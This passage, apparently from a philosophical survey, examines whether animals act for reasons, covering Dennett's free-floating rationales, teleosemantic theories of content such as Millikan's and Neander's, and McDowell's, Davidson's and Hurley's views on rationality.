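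Dennett's best defence is that a maker's intentions don't determine what an object is good for once it exists. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. If this is right, the fact that the robot had a maker may matter little to what its states mean four centuries later, and its case is close to ours.

Accepting this view means giving up the idea that people have special authority over what their own thoughts mean. An inner state may also have no exact meaning. For example, many animals, including fish, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg, who studied brains and behaviour, pointed out that before there were buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. The circuit might therefore mean "symmetry", "someone is looking" or "a predator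 is near". Dennett thinks we should prefer the reading that makes best sense of what the circuit does for the fish, and that no further fact could prove us wrong.

### Reasons that nobody has represented

Some ground-nesting birds draw predators away from their chicks by fluttering about as if they had a broken wing. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes at length from Dennett's 1983 discussion of this display. Dennett wrote out the reasoning a bird would need if it meant to deceive. The chicks are defenceless, and the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would chase an adult bird if it thought it could catch one, and a bird that seemed unable to fly would look catchable.

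Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this, and more likely that it feels a sudden urge to perform the display. But the display evolved because it deceives predators, so the reasoning still explains why birds perform it when they do. Dennett proposes to "pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype", which makes the rationale free-floating. Such a rationale can also support predictions. The eyespots on a moth's wings deceive predators that hunt by sight, so we shouldn't expect to find them where bats eat the moths and birds do not.

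Dennett distinguishes between there being a reason for a behaviour and an agent having that reason. His extreme case is an enzyme that corrects errors when a cell assembles proteins. Natural selection favoured the enzyme because it removes errors, so there is a reason for what it does, although the enzyme neither has that reason nor is aware that it is correcting errors.

The cuckoo chick is harder to classify, since Dennett allows that the rationale for pushing eggs out of the nest may be partly its own. To predict the pushing, it may help to say that the chick registers an egg and wants it out of the nest, but we need not add that it wants less competition for food. The chick could then have a very simple reason of its own, to get the egg out, while the rationale about competition would be nobody's.

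Dennett says that representing a reason gives an agent foresight, which evolution lacks. Someone planning a murder for an inheritance can foresee the benefit, and would presumably give up the plan if they learned that the will had changed. The chick cannot revise its behaviour in this way because it does not foresee the benefit.

New Savanna objects that the term "free-floating rationale" treats what is only an idea in the observer's mind as a thing in the world. On its account, the world contains a pattern of interaction between a bird, its chicks and a predator, and our idea of the rationale corresponds to that pattern. Dennett's comparison of rationales to centres of gravity suggests that he could agree with most of this, since a centre of gravity isn't an extra part of an object either. He wrote in 2014 that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists, and that free-floating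 rationales are no more ghostly than that.

### Whether selection needs beliefs

Dennett often writes that natural selection "recognises" or "appreciates" these rationales, or speaks of what Mother Nature had in mind. He means this as a metaphor, but he thinks we need the metaphor to see why evolution produced what it did, and that without it, unwanted detail would obscure the pattern.

Von Bülow tests this by taking the metaphor seriously. Suppose Mother Nature wants animals to reproduce and believes that good eyesight helps them survive. If this belief explains anything that the fact itself doesn't, it should sometimes be false. In a small group, the animals with better eyesight might all happen to die in a thunderstorm, and poor eyesight would spread by luck. Over many animals and generations, however, this becomes so unlikely that we can ignore it. We therefore never have to explain a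 trait by saying that Mother Nature wrongly thought it would help. The fact that the trait helps is enough to explain it without the supposed belief.

Von Bülow proposes a simpler *selection stance*, in which we treat a process only as one that keeps favouring more of some quality. On this view, the free-floating rationale of the broken-wing display consists of a few connections: a bird leaves more offspring if its chicks survive, the chicks are more likely to survive if the predator goes elsewhere, and the predator will follow a bird that looks like easy prey. He argues that these connections would be real even if no creature capable of noticing them had ever existed.

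He concedes that we need the intentional stance to understand why the display fools the predator, which has beliefs of a sort. But that means taking the stance towards animals, not towards evolution. His version seems better than Dennett's, since it keeps the rationales and drops the puzzling idea that something appreciates them. It also makes it easier to see how a rationale differs from an agent's reason. A rationale is a fact about what benefits what, and such facts can hold without anyone acting on them.

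### Whether selected design comes first

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan reverses Dennett's order of explanation. Dennett thinks we ultimately identify natural purposes by interpreting nature from the intentional stance, whereas Millikan thinks the stance works only because natural selection designed some animals to behave rationally.

Millikan's argument is about why we can trust our predictions. Suppose a corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, we have seen an animal act sensibly in only a few of the situations it could meet. We can expect it to act sensibly in the others only if its good behaviour so far is the result of design rather than accident. By design, Millikan means design by natural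 selection or by something that natural selection produced.

She adds that fitting a pattern explains nothing by itself. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday, we can infer that Johnny, who is one of them, was too, but not why. Likewise, an animal's record of rational behaviour gives us grounds to expect its next rational act but doesn't explain that act. Selection for behaving rationally does explain it.

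However, an animal can be well designed without being rational. A tortoise acts very sensibly when it pulls in its head, but it relies on a few simple tricks and need not notice much about its situation. Millikan calls animals rational only if they respond to many situations in many ways and take the wider context into account. Dennett once described the intentional stance as the assumption that a system has the best possible design, and she uses the tortoise as a counterexample. By Millikan's standard, the cuckoo chick's success doesn't make it rational, since it may need only one well-timed routine.

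In a 1993 paper, Dennett answers two other critics, Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett, but part of his reply bears on Millikan's view. Ringen had argued that biologists can establish what selection favoured without treating nature as if it had purposes. Dennett replied that biologists rely on the same idealising assumptions as people who interpret minds. Some snails, for example, have a parasite that castrates them. We can work out which response would be best for the snails by reasoning about good design, but that response may not evolve, because the snails may die out first.

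The example shows how hard it is to infer evolutionary history from design, but Millikan replies that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." She accepts that selection pressures sometimes conflict, as with the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. She thinks such cases leave particular functions unclear without making every function a matter of interpretation.

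Millikan seems right that a history of selection justifies our predictions. She then takes a larger step and concludes that rationality *is* something natural selection has selected for. But our grounds for expecting rational behaviour need not be part of what rational behaviour is.

### From competence to comprehension

If rationales can belong to animals to varying degrees, we need a way to tell the degree in a given case. Bennett suggested one in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. If no single physiological explanation covers just these behaviours, they are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat presumably fails this test, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

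Dennett replied that where one theorist sees a unifying concept, another may see shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. Animals can mislead us about this. For example, the digger wasp's inspection of its nest looks careful but is a rigid routine. With Bennett's test, we at least know what evidence to look for, because a list of reflexes should fail to cover new situations.

Dennett's later book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) sets out a scale of minds, which Clatterbuck examines in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018). *Darwinian* creatures have only the responses that evolution gave them. *Skinnerian* creatures also learn by trial and error. *Popperian* creatures can test actions on an internal model of the world before they act. *Gregorian* creatures have many such models and can think about them, for instance by considering whether two of them conflict.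 According to Clatterbuck, Dennett thinks that only humans are fully Gregorian, and that only humans genuinely comprehend what they do. Creatures lower on the scale have *competence without comprehension*, the ability to do the right thing without understanding why it is right.

On this scale the cuckoo chick's pushing is Darwinian, and the bird's learned pecking at red pellets is Skinnerian. Dretske counts only the pecking as acting for reasons. For Dennett, learning moves the bird up the scale but leaves it far from understanding its reasons.

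Dennett also proposes a rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence is enough to explain what it does. Clatterbuck points out that even simple processes can produce sophisticated-looking behaviour, given the right circumstances and experience. This means the rule will nearly always favour the simpler explanation, so it needs independent support. She thinks that support has to come from an account of how human comprehension evolved, and she finds two gaps in Dennett's.

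Dennett's account leaves unclear how Popperian creatures choose between the actions their models suggest, if they don't understand the models and aren't yet testing them by acting. Scoring the predicted outcomes may solve this problem. A chess program scores the positions its possible moves would lead to, and nobody thinks the scoring requires comprehension.

The other gap is more serious. Dennett thinks that words turned our ancestors into Gregorian creatures, but people may already have needed to grasp abstract relations between things to benefit from words. That grasp is a large part of the comprehension that words were supposed to explain. Dennett can reply that words help even people who barely understand them. For example, someone who says "hammer" to a carpenter may get a better repair than they could have imagined. As Clatterbuck notes, though, this works only if the carpenter is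 disposed to cooperate, and it still doesn't explain where the grasp of relations came from. If some creatures had that grasp before they had language, it is harder to justify denying comprehension to every animal without language.

### Reasons that people give each other

Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, agrees with Dennett that living things have purposes and that human reasoning evolved. But he denies that other organisms have distinct reasons for what they do. In his view, an organism's life has the goal of continuing and leaving descendants, and it can succeed or fail at this. But that goal doesn't determine how the organism should achieve it, or which feature of a situation is the reason for which response.

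One of his examples is the prairie dog that dives into its hole when the shadow of a child's kite passes over. The philosopher Robert Cummins says it has mistaken the kite for a predator. John Haugeland replied that we could equally say it has made no such mistake and is just easily spooked. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys raise the same difficulty. A call might indicate a kind of predator, where it is coming from, how urgent the danger is, or which way to run. Rouse thinks the monkeys respond to the whole situation at once and don't pick out any of these as a reason.

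In his account, separate reasons appeared with a new way of life. By 200,000 years ago, and probably much earlier, our ancestors foraged together for food that was valuable but hard to get. They had to tell one another about things out of sight, which favoured the development of language. Human life later divided into many practices, such as trade, worship and raising families, each with its own aims. These practices depended on one another and sometimes clashed, so people had to explain what they were doing and settle which aim should give way. To do that, they had to pick out particular considerations and say what each supported.

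Rouse also thinks Dennett fails to distinguish reasons why something happens, which even chemical bonds have, from reasons that favour it. A chess player's reason for moving a threatened piece is to avoid losing it, and this counts as a reason because winning matters to the player. Evolutionary explanations often concern whole populations and may give an individual no reason. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. In a sense, then, a population in a malarial region does better to keep the gene, but no one has a reason to inherit two copies.

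Rouse considers a reply on Dennett's behalf, that once people had learned to state reasons, they could recognise them in other organisms, and the patterns they recognised had been there all along. Rouse answers that biologists find these patterns by isolating single traits and holding the rest of the organism's way of life constant, which they do for their own purposes. The resulting models can be accurate without showing that the organism's life divides up in the same way.

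This is a good reason to be careful about attributing precise reasons to animals, but it may not trouble Dennett much, because he already holds that functions and meanings are often indefinite, in humans as well as in fish. Some cases are also clearer than others. It is hard to say exactly what a vervet's call is about, but there is little doubt that cuckoo chicks benefit from having the nest to themselves. The rationale for the chick's behaviour can be quite definite even though the chick has never represented it.

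## Teleosemantics: how selection gives inner states their content

For the cuckoo chick to have even a simple reason of its own, such as getting an egg out of the nest, some state inside it must be about the egg. That state must also be able to be wrong, as it would be if the thing in the nest were a pebble. Dretske held that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour. Teleosemanticists think natural selection can produce content too.

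### How a state can be wrong

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan takes a small fox for a cat. If her belief represented all its causes, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would be right.

Teleosemanticists treat a mistaken inner state much like a heart that has stopped pumping. The state fails to match the world in the way earlier states of its kind did when they were useful. This standard depends only on history, not on anyone thinking that the state *ought* to match the world.

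An effect can be a thing's function even if it rarely occurs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* gives a more extreme example. Human babies are rumoured to go into instant hibernation in very cold water. If they do, this response can have saved very few babies, but it has a function if it saved enough to establish the genes responsible.

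### Producers and consumers

Millikan treats every representation as a signal between two mechanisms. A *producer* makes the signal and a *consumer* responds to it, and natural selection or learning has fitted each to the other. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. With a mental representation, both mechanisms belong to one animal. The producer might be part of its visual system, and the consumer the part of its nervous system that controls a certain movement.

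To work out what a signal means, Millikan asks how the consumer's response to it has helped in the past. When a beaver splashes the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving saved them when there was something to escape from, and otherwise it only wasted energy. Danger at the time and place of the splash therefore explains why diving helped, so that is what the splash means. If there is no danger, the splash is false, even if the other beavers dive promptly.

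The direction and length of a honey bee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan imagines bees that follow an inaccurate dance but find nectar anyway, because a strong wind blows them off course. The dance is still wrong, because such luck doesn't explain how dances have generally helped bees. Bees also need mild weather and a route free of bee-eaters, but the dance isn't about these things, because it doesn't vary with them in any way that other bees could use.

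### An alarm that is usually false

A signal can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose an animal has an inner alarm that makes it run. Running when there is no predator does the animal 1 unit of harm, failing to run from a predator does 100, and we can ignore the harm from running when there is one. If the probability of a predator is *p*, staying put does 100*p* units of harm on average and running does 1 − *p*. Running is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 1/101, or about 1%.

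Now suppose that a predator is present on one occasion in 1,000, and that the alarm goes off on that occasion and on nine others. Over the 1,000 occasions, an animal that never ran would lose 100 units, and one that always ran would lose 999. An animal that ran only when the alarm went off would lose 9. Selection would strongly favour the alarm even though it is false nine times out of ten.

On Millikan's theory, the alarm means danger because whenever running helped, there was a predator to run from. Rustling leaves may set it off far more often, but running from leaves never helped an animal leave more offspring. An indicator in Dretske's strict sense must guarantee the condition it indicates, so if the alarm first had to be such an indicator, false alarms would prevent it from meaning danger.

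The alarm might instead mean "there is at least a 1% chance of danger", in which case it is nearly always right. The calculation does not rule this out, since a 1% chance is enough to make running worthwhile. Millikan would prefer "danger" because the presence of a predator, not merely the chance of one, explains why running saved the animals it saved. This is reasonable, but it depends on her choice to explain each success separately rather than ask what made running a good policy.

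### What the frog's signal means

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies but can also be pellets. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake.

On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal is false when a pellet causes it. The consumer of the signal is the mechanism that controls the tongue, and this mechanism helped earlier frogs by feeding them. It could do so only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here", and a pellet isn't food. The frog cannot see whether something is nutritious, but Millikan doesn't think it has to. She argues that no animal can see that property, so a tortoise could never represent anything as food if it had to see it.

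Critics object that this method makes the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped a frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing signals that match such conditions. This reply is delicate because the eye does not respond to nutrition either, so she has to say that a dark moving speck carries information about food but not about *healthy* food, even if most flies are healthy.

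On Karen Neander's producer-based theory, by contrast, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was selected to respond to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It could not have been selected for responding to nutrition, because it has never done so. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and Neander can count this as a mistake.

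Neander also has to explain why the signal isn't about the pattern of light in the frog's eye, since the visual system responds to that too. She answers that the system was selected for responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. She thinks her theory fits the science of vision better than Millikan's because, according to mainstream theories of perception, animals represent the visible features of things before any deeper properties. But her theory covers only sensory states. It could not explain thoughts about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow does not cause them.

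Other philosophers propose that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", or simply "fly". Some think it has no exact meaning. David Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have states with definite contents, but he later gave this up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's signal is indefinite only in the mild way that vague words are, and that human beliefs need not have the same problem.

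### Fodor on selection and selection for

Jerry Fodor drew a much more drastic conclusion from the frog. Suppose all the flies in a pond are black specks and all the black specks are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black specks will catch the same things and leave equally many offspring. *Against Darwinism* argues that any process that selects the first frog would select the second too. But being selected *for* catching flies is different from being selected *for* catching specks, just as wanting to catch a fly is different from wanting to catch a speck. Teleosemantics needs facts about what traits were selected for, and Fodor thinks natural selection does not provide them.

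To tell the two apart, we would have to know what would have happened if the specks had not been flies. Fodor considers two things that might settle this: a mind, or a law about which traits win. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, she is selecting for market value, even if the flowers that sell best also have the biggest roots, because she has market value in mind. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor doubts that there are any laws about which traits win, since a trait that helps in one place often does harm in another. Being green may hide an animal only against a green background. He concludes that natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have.

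The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a case that suggests a third possibility. Someone pours pebbles into a sieve with round holes. All the round pebbles are red, and the square ones are other colours. Only red pebbles fall through, but the sieve sorts them by shape. Fodor agrees, and accepts that the sieve's structure determines what would happen to a round green pebble. He denies that this helps Darwinians, because natural selection involves competition, whereas the sieve would work the same way with a single pebble.

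This seems to concede most of what his opponents need. The frog's digestion determines that it would starve in a pond where the black specks were pellets, just as the round holes determine what would happen to the green pebble. Competition affects how many more offspring a well-fed frog leaves than a hungry one, but not which property of flies feeds frogs. We also don't need a law that holds in every habitat to explain what happened in one of them.

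A harder problem arises when several properties contribute to a trait's success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. They take up more oxygen, so they can climb higher, reach better pasture and survive longer. The altered form was selected for all of these effects. In the frog's case, the speck's darkness and movement set off the tongue, and its nutrients then fed the frog. The speck's appearance and its nutrients were both necessary, so we cannot work out from the history of selection which of them the signal represents. Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about how frogs evolved and still disagree about the pellet, because Millikan looks to the signal's consumer and Neander to its producer.

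### Which histories count

Most teleosemanticists allow that processes other than natural selection can create functions. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes three processes that can stabilise a kind of behaviour. Natural selection does so over generations, and learning from feedback does so within one animal's life. The third process is the persistence of the organism itself, since behaviour that helps an animal survive also preserves its disposition to behave that way again. Like learning, this happens within a single life, but it need not change the animal's dispositions.

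Shea thinks representation requires more than a stabilised outcome. The system must also be able to produce that outcome in response to different inputs and in different conditions, using internal parts that carry information about the world or mirror its structure. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes would fail this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes could just about pass. Whether the scarlet gilia's inner state represents anything would likewise depend partly on how many kinds of input can turn its flowers pale.

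Justin Garson extends the idea of selection to the brain. Some connections between neurons last while others disappear, depending partly on what they do. Connections don't have offspring, so this isn't ordinary natural selection. Garson argues that it should still count as selection, because some members of a group last longer than others as a result of their effects. A connection could then have a function that nothing in the animal's ancestors had. The theory needs some restriction, since hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones without having the function of being hard. But if Garson is right, an individual brain can acquire new functions even where nothing has rewarded the animal's behaviour, so evolution and learning by reward are not the only sources of function.

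Millikan explains new functions in another way. A photocopier's function is to copy whatever someone puts into it, so once it contains a particular page, it has the function of copying that page, even if nobody has copied it before. Similarly, ducklings inherit a mechanism for learning what their mother looks like. When a duckling learns to recognise its mother, this mechanism gives its memory of her a new function. On this view, the contents of learned states also depend on natural selection, because it produced the mechanisms for learning.

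Papineau holds that a desire represents the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and that a belief represents the condition that guarantees actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If someone wants food and a belief leads them to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. People also have desires that nobody has had before, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could answer that they build such desires out of concepts that already have content. The same answer might help with someone who climbs out of a window for the first time because they think the stairs are on fire, a case that Dretske's theory handles badly. But Papineau would need to explain how the concepts get their content and keep it in new combinations.

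### Signals that describe and direct at once

A frog may have nothing as complicated as a belief and a desire. Millikan's account of simpler states starts from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a list of groceries is a shopping list, the contents of the bag should match the list. If the same list is an inventory of what someone has bought, it should match the contents of the bag. A desire is like the shopping list because it *directs*, and a belief is like the inventory because it *describes*. Millikan thinks the simplest representations do both at once. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

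When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call helps only if there is food, so it describes the situation, roughly as "here's food now". It was also selected because it makes the chicks come, so it directs them, roughly as "come here now and eat". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to movement, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out that they should go to the hen.

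A pushmi-pullyu representation is therefore more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. A belief is useful only when combined with a goal, and a desire only when combined with information about how to satisfy it, so an animal needs some capacity for inference before it can benefit from having them separately. This separation gives people a kind of freedom that the chicks lack. Fred's belief that there is beer in the fridge takes him to the kitchen if he wants one, but it might keep him out if he were trying to stop drinking.

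People may have pushmi-pullyu representations too. Millikan suggests that an intention is one, since it both directs what a person will do and describes their future, which lets them plan around it. Having such states therefore does not show that a creature is simple, which depends on whether it also has other kinds of representation.

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) warns that English sentences only roughly convey what these states mean. The frog's signal doesn't quite mean "there's a fly here now", because the frog has no contrasting signal for "there's no fly here now" or "there's a cat here now". It doesn't quite mean "snap here now" either. This makes it harder to say what the frog's reason would be, if it had one.

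Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this account, combined with the main claims of teleosemantics, implies that *all* representations both describe and direct. If he is right, a human belief does both, just as a hen's call does. Millikan could still say that beliefs work differently, because they combine with other beliefs and desires in inference.

### From content to reasons

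Millikan draws the line in a different place from Dretske. For her, a purpose is *intentional* only if the animal achieves it by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. In her example, someone smiles whenever she blinks, until the smiles have conditioned her to blink more. Her blinking now has the function of producing smiles, but thoughts of smiles play no part in causing it. "Whether learned or unlearned, differential responses are not thoughts," she writes. Learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intentional purpose, and the bird that learned to peck at red pellets would need more than a history of reward to have one.

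Even an intentional purpose may not be a reason. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan holds that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a *normalizing explanation*, which shows that something happened because a system worked, or failed to work, as it was designed to. For example, we give a normalizing explanation when we say that the dishes are clean because they have been through the dishwasher. She accepts that reasons, as such, are not causes, because a state's content depends on its history, and having a certain history does not give a state any power to move muscles.

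This gives up what Dretske most wanted, but it avoids Ludwig's objection that content comes too late to explain how a state took control of behaviour, because Millikan does not claim that content explains this. Her account needs something further to pick out reasons, though, since she also counts it as a normalizing explanation that a bear is asleep because it is winter, and nobody would call winter the bear's reason for sleeping. For human beliefs, she adds that they perform their functions through inference.

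Millikan is more cautious about animals in her recent writing. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she suggests that mice, and perhaps all nonhuman animals, learn only how to do things and never that something is the case. According to Springle's *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, an earlier essay of hers had allowed that some animals might reason practically in perception, by trying out actions in their heads. In her *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan says that she would have to think again about whether animals are rational in any sense.

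Carolyn Price comes closest to claiming that unlearned behaviour can be done for reasons. She discusses the *kimu*, creatures that Paul Pietroski invented as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the *snorf*, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously want to see red. They may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. On Millikan's theory, however, their inner state represents the absence of snorf.

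Price accepts this result. She thinks we attribute content in order to make sense of behaviour as rational, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. It is a better reason, but that doesn't make it the kimu's reason. Lowering childhood obesity is a better reason for a sugar tax than a husband's profits, but the corrupt finance minister still acts for the profits. The red flag is good evidence of what moves the kimu, and Price's interpretation seems to credit them with a free-floating rationale.

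Other teleosemanticists claim less. Neander and Peter Schulte think the contents we attribute to simple perceptual systems should serve the sciences of mind and brain, whether or not those contents make the behaviour look reasonable. Shea says people's reasons are mental contents, but he sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states and offers a theory of simpler representations. On Papineau's theory, natural selection can give a desire its content, so unlearned behaviour could come from a belief and a desire, but the theory does not show that any particular animal has beliefs and desires.

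The same choice arises for the cuckoo chick. Suppose a signal from its senses sets off the pushing. On Neander's approach, the signal would represent something the chick can detect, perhaps a round, solid thing in the nest. On Millikan's, it might mean something closer to "rival here", because pushing helped earlier chicks by removing rivals. That reading puts much of the evolutionary rationale into the chick's own state. But a pushmi-pullyu signal with either content could produce the push without the chick wanting anything the push would bring about.

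## Views on which present capacities matter, not origins

Dretske, Dennett and the teleosemanticists look to the past to determine what an animal is doing now. Other philosophers look at its present abilities but disagree about which ones matter. Some require a creature to reflect on its reasons, while others require only flexible behaviour that can go wrong. A third group thinks that many creatures are agents but do not act for reasons.

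### Taking something as a reason

A woman who feels an urge to run from a dog can ask whether the dog is dangerous and whether running would make things worse. She may then decide to stand still. A rabbit with the same urge just runs. The philosopher John McDowell accepts that danger is a reason for an animal to flee, and that the animal flees because of it. But he thinks the animal responds to the danger *as a reason* only if it can step back from its urge and ask whether to act on it.

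As Macdonald explains in *The Two Natures*, McDowell accepts that animals know things, and holds that a cat can be genuinely aware of its prey. But the cat cannot weigh evidence, check whether its beliefs fit together, or think through the consequences of what it does. McDowell thinks that a reason can move such a creature only in the way any cause does. He also thinks that such reflection requires concepts, and that only creatures with language have them.

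The best argument for this view starts from the idea that an explanation citing someone's reasons should include what the person saw in favour of the act. If a creature cannot see anything as favouring an act, no such explanation of its behaviour is available, however well the behaviour suits the situation. Stampe complained that Dretske left out this part of the explanation.

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), arguing from self-awareness. People are aware of their own desires, so they can ask whether to act on them. Once they ask, they need a reason, and the strength of the desire isn't enough. An animal without this awareness never faces the question. In later work, Korsgaard allows that animals still act. Their instincts determine how they respond to what they perceive, and because those instincts are part of their nature, the resulting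 movements are their own. On this view, the cuckoo chick acts when it pushes the egg, but not for a reason.

Davidson later took a stricter view, denying that animals without language have the mental states that actions require. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, therefore cites him as the clearest case of a theory built around human beings. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that a creature with beliefs must be capable of being surprised when a belief turns out to be false. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, Davidson thought, they must notice that their belief was false, so they need the concept of a belief. He argued that a creature could acquire this concept only by communicating with others about a world they share.

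The coin example seems to show less than this. Someone needs the concept of a belief to think "I was wrong", but an animal that finds no food in the usual place might search harder and then look elsewhere without any thought about its earlier expectation. Davidson would deny that this is real surprise, but then we need a separate argument that beliefs require real surprise.

All three philosophers would treat the bird that learned to peck at red pellets just as they treat the cuckoo chick, because the trained bird still cannot ask whether its new habit is a good one.

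### Bees that follow no rules

McDowell took the phrase "the space of reasons" from Wilfrid Sellars, who had worked on a related puzzle about language. If speaking means following rules, a child would have to understand the rules before it could speak, and understanding them seems to require a language. The alternative seems to be that our speech merely happens to fit the rules, as the planets' motions fit the equations for their orbits.

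In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars used the honey bee's dance to show that there is a third possibility besides following a rule and conforming to one by accident, which he called *pattern-governed behaviour*. A bee returning from a clover field makes a series of turns and wiggles. It has no idea of the dance as a whole, so it isn't following a rule. But each wiggle fits the dance because some earlier bees had nervous systems that produced this pattern, the pattern helped other bees find food, and so this kind of nervous system spread. Today's bee therefore makes each wiggle because of the pattern that wiggle belongs to, although no bee ever had the pattern in mind.

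He thought children start to speak in much the same way, with adults in place of natural selection. The adults know the rules and encourage utterances that fit them, so the child says the right things because they are right, even before it can follow a rule. Later it learns to state the rules and criticise its own speech and other people's.

This lets the demanding view accept nearly everything Dennett says about why the cuckoo chick pushes. Sellars's comparison also shows why someone might think origins don't matter here. Natural selection shaped the bee and teaching shaped the child, but at first the behaviour of both is only pattern-governed. The child goes on to follow rules because of what it becomes able to do.

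### Infants and three-year-olds

The demanding view excludes newborn babies, and McDowell accepts this. He thinks people acquire their rational abilities by growing up among others and learning a language. According to Macdonald, McDowell compares this to the development of secondary sexual characteristics, since both are part of normal human maturation. Babies' inability to reason is therefore not a problem for him.

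Slightly older children are a serious problem for Davidson. Hurley describes an experiment in which a helper watches someone hide a reward in one of two boxes, but the child cannot see which. The helper leaves, and the child watches the hider swap the boxes. When the helper comes back and points to the wrong box, children over five choose the other one. Children under four generally choose the box the helper points to, and their results closely match those of spoken false-belief tests. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier, but attempts to replicate these have had mixed results.

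If having beliefs requires grasping that beliefs can be false, as Davidson held, many three-year-olds might have none. But a three-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard can tell us that she wants the biscuits and that they are on the top shelf. Davidson later admitted that we lack good ways to describe the stages between having no thoughts and having fully formed ones. He is probably right, but this makes it harder to insist that only a creature with fully formed thoughts can act for a reason.

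McDowell and Korsgaard can say more about the three-year-old, since she may be able to wonder whether to climb on the chair even if she doesn't understand false beliefs. But on their view, a one-year-old who pulls a cloth to bring a toy within reach would still have no reason for pulling it, though the same child may do the same thing for a reason a few years later. Defenders of the demanding view have to say that the two acts differ in kind because of something the older child *could* do, even if she doesn't stop to think on this occasion.

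Macdonald questions whether human reason is as separate from the rest of nature as McDowell supposes. McDowell grants that other animals also acquire a "second nature" as they mature, and that biologists can explain how. Macdonald asks why the same kind of explanation wouldn't work for children. He thinks that selection, which for him includes reinforcement during an individual's life, could provide the standards that reasoning must meet. McDowell would probably answer that these are the wrong standards, since a heart that fails to pump has not made an error of reasoning. That seems correct, but it shows only that reasoning is special, and leaves open whether a creature must be able to reason about its reasons to have any.

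### Reasons that work in only one setting

Hurley thinks the demanding view comes from taking reasons for belief as the model for all reasons. Even if a belief needs grounds that the believer can put into concepts, it doesn't follow that an action does. In her view, an animal can have its own reasons for acting if it meets two conditions.

The first requirement is flexibility. The animal must be able to pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends, so that what it perceives doesn't fix what it does. The second is that the animal must be able to make mistakes, which requires a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another.

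Neither condition requires the animal to apply what it knows to every subject. Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C. It works out that A dominates C and uses this in pursuing various goals. The same monkey might know that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and tree B more than tree C, yet be unable to work out that tree A has more than tree C. Evolution could have provided this kind of inference only for social life, where it was most useful. The monkey would then have what Hurley calls an island of practical rationality.

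Her best illustration is an experiment by Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee called Sheba. Sheba was shown two dishes of sweets and pointed to one. Another chimpanzee received the sweets in that dish, and Sheba received the rest. She should have pointed to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When the real sweets returned, she went back to choosing the larger amount.

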